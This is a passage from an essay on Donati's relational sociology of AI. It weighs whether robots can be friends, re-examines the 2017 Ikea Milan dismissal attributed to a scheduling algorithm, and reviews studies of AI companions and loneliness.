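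On this view, Donati argues from the robot's properties even though he calls his sociology relational. He decides what the robot is, then infers what relation the child can have with it. Gunkel and Coeckelbergh would start with the robot's role in the household and the family's responsibilities towards it. They think people who dismiss an AI as "just a machine" overlook how language and culture shape moral standing.

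Henrik Skaug Sætra objects that the way people relate to something depends on its properties, so the relational approach is really a properties approach. Gunkel and Coeckelbergh answer that properties do matter, but only as they appear to people within a relation, because nobody has access to what a thing is in itself. Donati would reject this answer because, as a critical realist, he thinks it is a fallacy to replace what exists with what people observe or say about it.

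Gunkel and Coeckelbergh have the stronger case on moral consideration. A family has to decide how to treat a robot before anyone has settled whether it is sentient, and people can owe consideration to a river or a dog without expecting anything back. But friendship needs two willing parties. If it depended only on how the other party appeared, someone who faked friendship and was never found out would be a friend. Donati is therefore right to ask what the robot is, even if his answer is too quick.

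### A friend's biography

Thomasin Coggins agrees with Donati that robots cannot be friends, but does not base this on the human body or on a definition that mentions humans. In *Friends are not "electric" (characters)*, Coggins (2025) responds to philosophers, including Coeckelbergh and John Danaher, who compare friendship to a performance. Their argument draws on the sociologist Erving Goffman, who likened everyday behaviour to acting. Human friends sometimes feign interest in a dull story or praise a haircut they dislike, and nobody can see into their minds to check. If they are still friends, the argument goes, a robot that consistently behaves like a friend is one too.

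Coggins replies that people have to stop performing in order to become friends. The main example is a gay man who passes as straight at his office because he fears discrimination. He gradually comes to trust one colleague and tells them he is gay. In doing so, he stops performing and shares something true about his life. The colleague may respond badly, or the two may later find they have little in common, but he has made a friendship possible. Coggins argues that people always have to share some true biographical information to enter a friendship, and that robots cannot do so because they have no experiences and therefore no biography.

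This explains what is wrong in the child's case more clearly than Donati's argument about communication. The robot's story that it was also afraid of the dark when it was new may comfort the child, but it is false. The robot could truthfully say that it got a new battery in March, but on Coggins's view this would not be a biography, because the robot did not live through the event.

The condition may be too strict for some human friendships. Two men who have fished together for years may have told each other very little, though they have shared the experience of fishing. The argument also depends on the claim that robots experience nothing. Coggins defends this claim by arguing that AI research is nowhere near producing a conscious machine, a judgement about the technology that could change. A machine that did have experiences could meet the condition, whatever its body was made of.

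Coggins also points out that robots almost always send what their users tell them to the manufacturer. A child who confides in a robot may therefore be telling a company as well. The colleague at the office, by contrast, kept the man's secret and went on behaving as though the man were straight.

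## The Ikea dismissal and AI companions: effects on relations between people

In Donati's view, a robot or program that is not a relational subject can still help to produce relational goods among people. It can also help to produce relational evils, which are harms that come from the way people relate rather than from anyone's bad intentions. If a hospital puts its rota online, for example, nurses may find it easier to cover for each other, but they may also stop asking each other for favours because the software handles every swap. Donati's own example is the dismissal of a worker from an Ikea store near Milan in 2017.

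### The dismissal

Donati writes that on 21 November 2017 Ikea's algorithm fired Marica, a 39-year-old mother of two young children, one of them disabled. The algorithm had assigned her a 7 a.m. start. She came at 9, when her old shift began, because she had to look after the children and take the disabled child to therapy. She had already told her manager about the problem, and he had promised to bear it in mind. But in Donati's words, "the algorithm worked on its own and fired her". He adds that the company later dismissed other workers for not following the algorithm.

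Press reports confirm much of this story. *Ikea faces backlash in Italy after laying off single mother* (The Local, 2017) identifies the worker as Marica Ricutti, who had been with Ikea for 17 years and said that her bosses had given her unwritten assurances of a more flexible schedule. *Ikea, licenziati una madre con figlio disabile e padre*, on the Italian news site Blitz Quotidiano, quotes a newspaper article saying that software set the shifts of Ikea's 6,500 employees in Italy every March and September, based on customer flow, staff numbers and each department's needs. The site's own report opens with the question of who fired the mother if an algorithm drew up the shifts.

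It seems that managers did. According to The Local, Ikea had warned Ricutti earlier that month about missing her timetable on two occasions, and then sent her a letter of dismissal. A Milan judge rejected her claim that the dismissal was discriminatory. Blitz Quotidiano's *Ikea, giudice respinge ricorso mamma licenziata* gives the judge's reasons. When Ikea changed the shifts in June 2017, it had accepted 15 of the 17 scheduling needs that Ricutti called indispensable and had asked other coordinators to be flexible. On two days, however, she had set her own hours without telling her manager, the first time without a specific family reason. She had also closed her till in the restaurant at peak time to take a break.

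In November 2018, the same judge upheld the dismissal again (ANSA, 2018). According to Blitz Quotidiano's *Marica Ricutti, mamma con figlio disabile, licenziata*, the judge treated an insult that Ricutti had shouted at a superior as insubordination, but did not make her pay Ikea's costs. Ricutti had kept to her old shifts partly on a union official's advice, and the judge accepted that she had spoken under real strain at home and at work. Her union said it would appeal.

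Donati is therefore probably wrong that the algorithm fired her. The algorithm may not have set the early start either, because the judge dated the change of shifts to June, and the software reportedly ran in March and September. Donati's remark about other dismissals is also doubtful. Blitz Quotidiano mentions a father of two in Bari whom Ikea dismissed for overrunning a break by five minutes, but does not connect his dismissal with the algorithm.

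The case may still involve a relational evil, because the judge had to decide whether Ikea had legal grounds for the dismissal and whether it had discriminated, not whether the scheduling system had damaged relations at the store. In the BBC's *Ikea in Italy row over sacked Milan single mum*, a union representative says that innovations such as algorithms had made it harder to allow for workers' individual circumstances. The judge held that Ricutti had damaged the relationship of trust with her employer. Donati counts trust as a relational good, so he would ask how Ikea, Ricutti and the new schedule had each contributed to its loss. Ricutti had worked at Ikea for 17 years when a dispute about early mornings led to shouting, strikes by her colleagues and two court rulings. It seems fair to call this a relational evil, but nobody has shown how much of it the software caused.

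Donati also cites a study of British banks by Laaser and Bolton (2017), which fits his argument better. They found that when banks introduced electronic monitoring of staff performance, co-workers became more detached from each other and had more conflicts. The harm here is to relations among colleagues and does not depend on a computer having dismissed anyone.

### Who answers for the machine

Donati argues that the algorithm was not an "individual-in-relation", and so not a person, because it only followed its rules, without regard to Ricutti's family. He calls its personality a "convenient managerial fiction". It is convenient because managers can blame the algorithm for an inhuman decision and apologise for not being able to do otherwise.

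The court reports make this warning more persuasive, but they also count against Donati's use of it. His own account says that an algorithm fired Ricutti, which hides the managers who did. In the statements that the BBC and Blitz Quotidiano reported, Ikea defended the dismissal as its own decision and blamed her conduct, not the software.

Archer similarly suspected that the European Parliament's "electronic persons" would protect designers and sellers. She noted that the Parliament also considered a compulsory insurance scheme for robot users, and that one legal commentary assumed companies would sell electronic persons. If Ikea's scheduling program had held that status, a worker might have had to seek compensation from the program, while the firm that wrote it and the managers who used it avoided liability.

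Archer and Donati agree that people can use a machine's supposed personhood to avoid responsibility. Donati would respond by denying that the machine is a person, whereas Archer wants robots that are persons to have rights as well.

Archer's comparison of electronic persons with companies also suggests a use for the proposal. Because Ikea is a legal person, Ricutti could sue it without working out which manager made the decision. An injured party might likewise be able to claim from an electronic person with compulsory insurance. Whether this would protect victims or manufacturers depends on whether the manufacturers also remain liable.

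### Hybridisation

The Ikea case belongs to a wider process that Donati calls hybridisation, in which digital machines and their ways of operating become entangled with human social life, and each affects the other. People who use a technology constantly may begin to see themselves and others in terms of how the technology works. One of his examples is a person who says they do not use their blog but *are* their blog. They once wrote it to communicate with others, but now their identity is in the blog.

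Archer does not find the concept useful, because humans have been hybrids throughout recorded history. People grew taller and stronger from better nutrition when they began to herd animals, and she sees pacemakers and artificial limbs as later steps in the same process. She prefers to study the synergy between people and robots, meaning what they achieve by working together.

Her examples are all changes to the body, whereas Donati is mainly concerned with how people reflect and relate to each other. Clocks and money would have been better examples, because they changed what people expected of one another long before computers did. Donati compares the digital code to money, which he thinks came to dominate power, influence and moral commitment in modern society. Hybridisation in his sense is probably old too, although a machine that can hold a conversation may affect people in ways that a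 clock could not.

Donati thinks the result depends on how people reflect on the machine and on their relations with others. He lists five ways in which a person's reflexivity can stand to a machine. Suppose a manager receives the week's shifts from a scheduling program:

1. Her reflexivity may depend on the machine. She identifies with its way of working, and takes the program's schedule for her own judgement.
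2. It may be autonomous. She uses the program as a simple tool, much like a calculator, and decides for herself who should work when.
3. It may be critical, which Donati also calls meta-reflexive. She keeps asking what the schedule is for and how it affects the staff, and changes how she uses the program accordingly.
4. It may be impeded. She is so absorbed in the routine of processing schedules that she hardly reflects at all.
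5. It may be fractured. She follows the program one week and overrules it the next, with no clear idea why.

The list is useful for showing that the same program can have different effects depending on who uses it, but less useful for classifying real people. A manager with dependent reflexivity and one with impeded reflexivity would both approve the schedule unchanged, and Donati does not explain how an observer could tell them apart. If the judge's findings are right, Ricutti's managers fit neither description, because they had rearranged the shifts to accommodate most of her requests.

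### Relational steering

Donati describes three ways in which a society might respond to hybridisation. In the adaptive scenario, it sets no goal in advance, but tries out new technologies for the opportunities they offer and limits the harms as they appear. In the turbulent scenario, it welcomes every kind of hybrid as progress, so treating robots as human and adding machinery to human bodies both become normal. In the relationally steered scenario, it tries to distinguish the forms of hybridisation that are good for human relations from those that are not. Makers and users design technologies together to help people create relational goods. Donati prefers this last scenario, though he admits it is much harder to achieve than reducing harm.

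Relational steering has three steps: observation, diagnosis and guidance. People first define the problem the AI should solve as part of a particular set of relations. They then assess whether the AI is contributing to relational goods or relational evils, and finally modify the AI and the way it works.

Donati's example is a self-driving car. Observation means detecting the people and objects around the car and calculating how their relations to one another may soon change. Diagnosis means recognising that a collision is possible. Guidance means regulating these relations to make the journey safer, including by enabling the person in the driver's seat to intervene.

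This example is an odd choice because the relations are mostly distances and speeds, and a car that tracked them well would just be a good self-driving car. A pedestrian who crosses safely in front of it does not form a "we" with anyone. The car also carries out all three steps itself, whereas Donati insists elsewhere that human managers must supervise an algorithm and handle the cases it cannot.

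The Ikea store would have been a better illustration. Observation would include Ricutti's sons, whose school and therapy depended on her hours, and the coordinators whom Ikea asked to be flexible on her behalf. In the diagnosis, managers and staff would ask whether the schedule was making colleagues more willing to help each other or more resentful. For guidance, managers might let staff agree on swaps before the program fixed the shifts. None of this requires the program to be a relational subject, though Donati expects engineers to be able to build systems that take people's needs and relationships into account.

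Donati admits that he knows of no practical examples already in place. The closest he offers is the idea of "distributed responsibility", in which everyone who produces, distributes or uses a product shares responsibility for its effects. In a note on the steered scenario, he refers readers to the journal *Relational Social Work* for practical examples. It is hard to know whether relational steering would work better than ordinary harm reduction until someone tries it with a particular technology and publishes the results.

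### Care robots and AI companions

Donati's criterion for the steered scenario is that technologies should enrich human relations without completely absorbing or replacing them. He opens his 2021 chapter with a French debate about using robots to care for elderly people, which ended with the question of whether technology can produce a human relationship.

Archer was more hopeful about such robots. She suggested that they could relieve loneliness among frail old people who live alone, because the robots would never tire of hearing the same stories. They could also supply names and places that the old people were distressed to have forgotten, and show them pictures of their children or of houses they once lived in.

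On Donati's criterion, much depends on how the family and staff respond to the robot. A robot that helps a woman remember her grandson's name before he visits enriches their relationship, but it has replaced him if he stops visiting because she has it. Donati expects that new technologies could free people to do more work in care and education, but a care home could instead use the time saved to employ fewer staff.

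The criterion is harder to apply to someone who has no visitors. A robot cannot replace relations that do not exist, and it may be better than no company. But a neighbour or social worker might feel less need to call if the robot is there, so it could still prevent a relation from starting. Some human relations are also worth replacing, at least for a time. For example, someone who talks to a chatbot instead of a violent partner has probably not lost a relational good.

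Researchers can now study such effects on a large scale through AI companions, the chatbots that people use for friendship or romance. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (2026), in *Psychological Science*, is a 12-month study of more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries. Because the researchers followed the same people, they could examine whether those who turned to AI later became lonelier, and whether lonely people later turned to AI. The Star (2026), in *Lonely?*, reports that talking to chatbots did not make people less lonely. The article's headline makes the stronger claim that chatbots make people lonelier.

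A study of this kind gives better evidence about the order of events than a single survey does, but people still choose whether to use a chatbot. A failing marriage, for example, might lead someone to start using one and also make them lonelier. The researchers tracked major life events, which helps, but they could not track everything. In a randomised trial, researchers would assign people by chance to use a companion or not, and compare how lonely they felt and how much time they spent with other people. Both measurements matter for Donati's criterion, because a chatbot could make someone feel less lonely while they saw less of their friends.

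For a larger survey, published in November 2026, Gallup and the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital questioned about 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 online in 16 countries. Gault (2026) reports in *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* that 33% had used AI as a companion, 68% had asked it for advice, and about 93% had at least one strong in-person friendship. If these percentages refer to the same respondents, at least three-quarters of those who used AI as a companion also had a strong in-person friendship, so AI had not entirely replaced human friendship for most of them.

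The survey does not show whether they saw their friends less often as a result. Young people who used AI as a friend reported more loneliness, and those with online-only friends were more likely to use it for companionship. But the researchers say they cannot tell whether loneliness leads people to AI, whether AI affects their social lives, or whether something else explains the connection. They also cannot tell whether AI companionship adds to human relationships or replaces them.

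Among respondents with an AI companion, almost half of Australians but only 12% of Poles rated the relationship as high quality. In most countries, the most common rating was medium. The researchers warn against comparing these ratings closely with those for human friends, because young people may expect different things from each.

None of these measurements could show whether the machine shares a relational good. They record what the human feels and does, but a relational good in Donati's sense requires both parties to produce and enjoy it. An Australian teenager's high rating is evidence that the teenager values the relationship, but the chatbot might produce the same conversations even if nothing mattered to it. A randomised trial would have the same limit, even if it showed that companions made people less lonely and more sociable. Harmful effects would not rule out a shared relational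 good either, since a possessive human friend can also cut someone off from other people.
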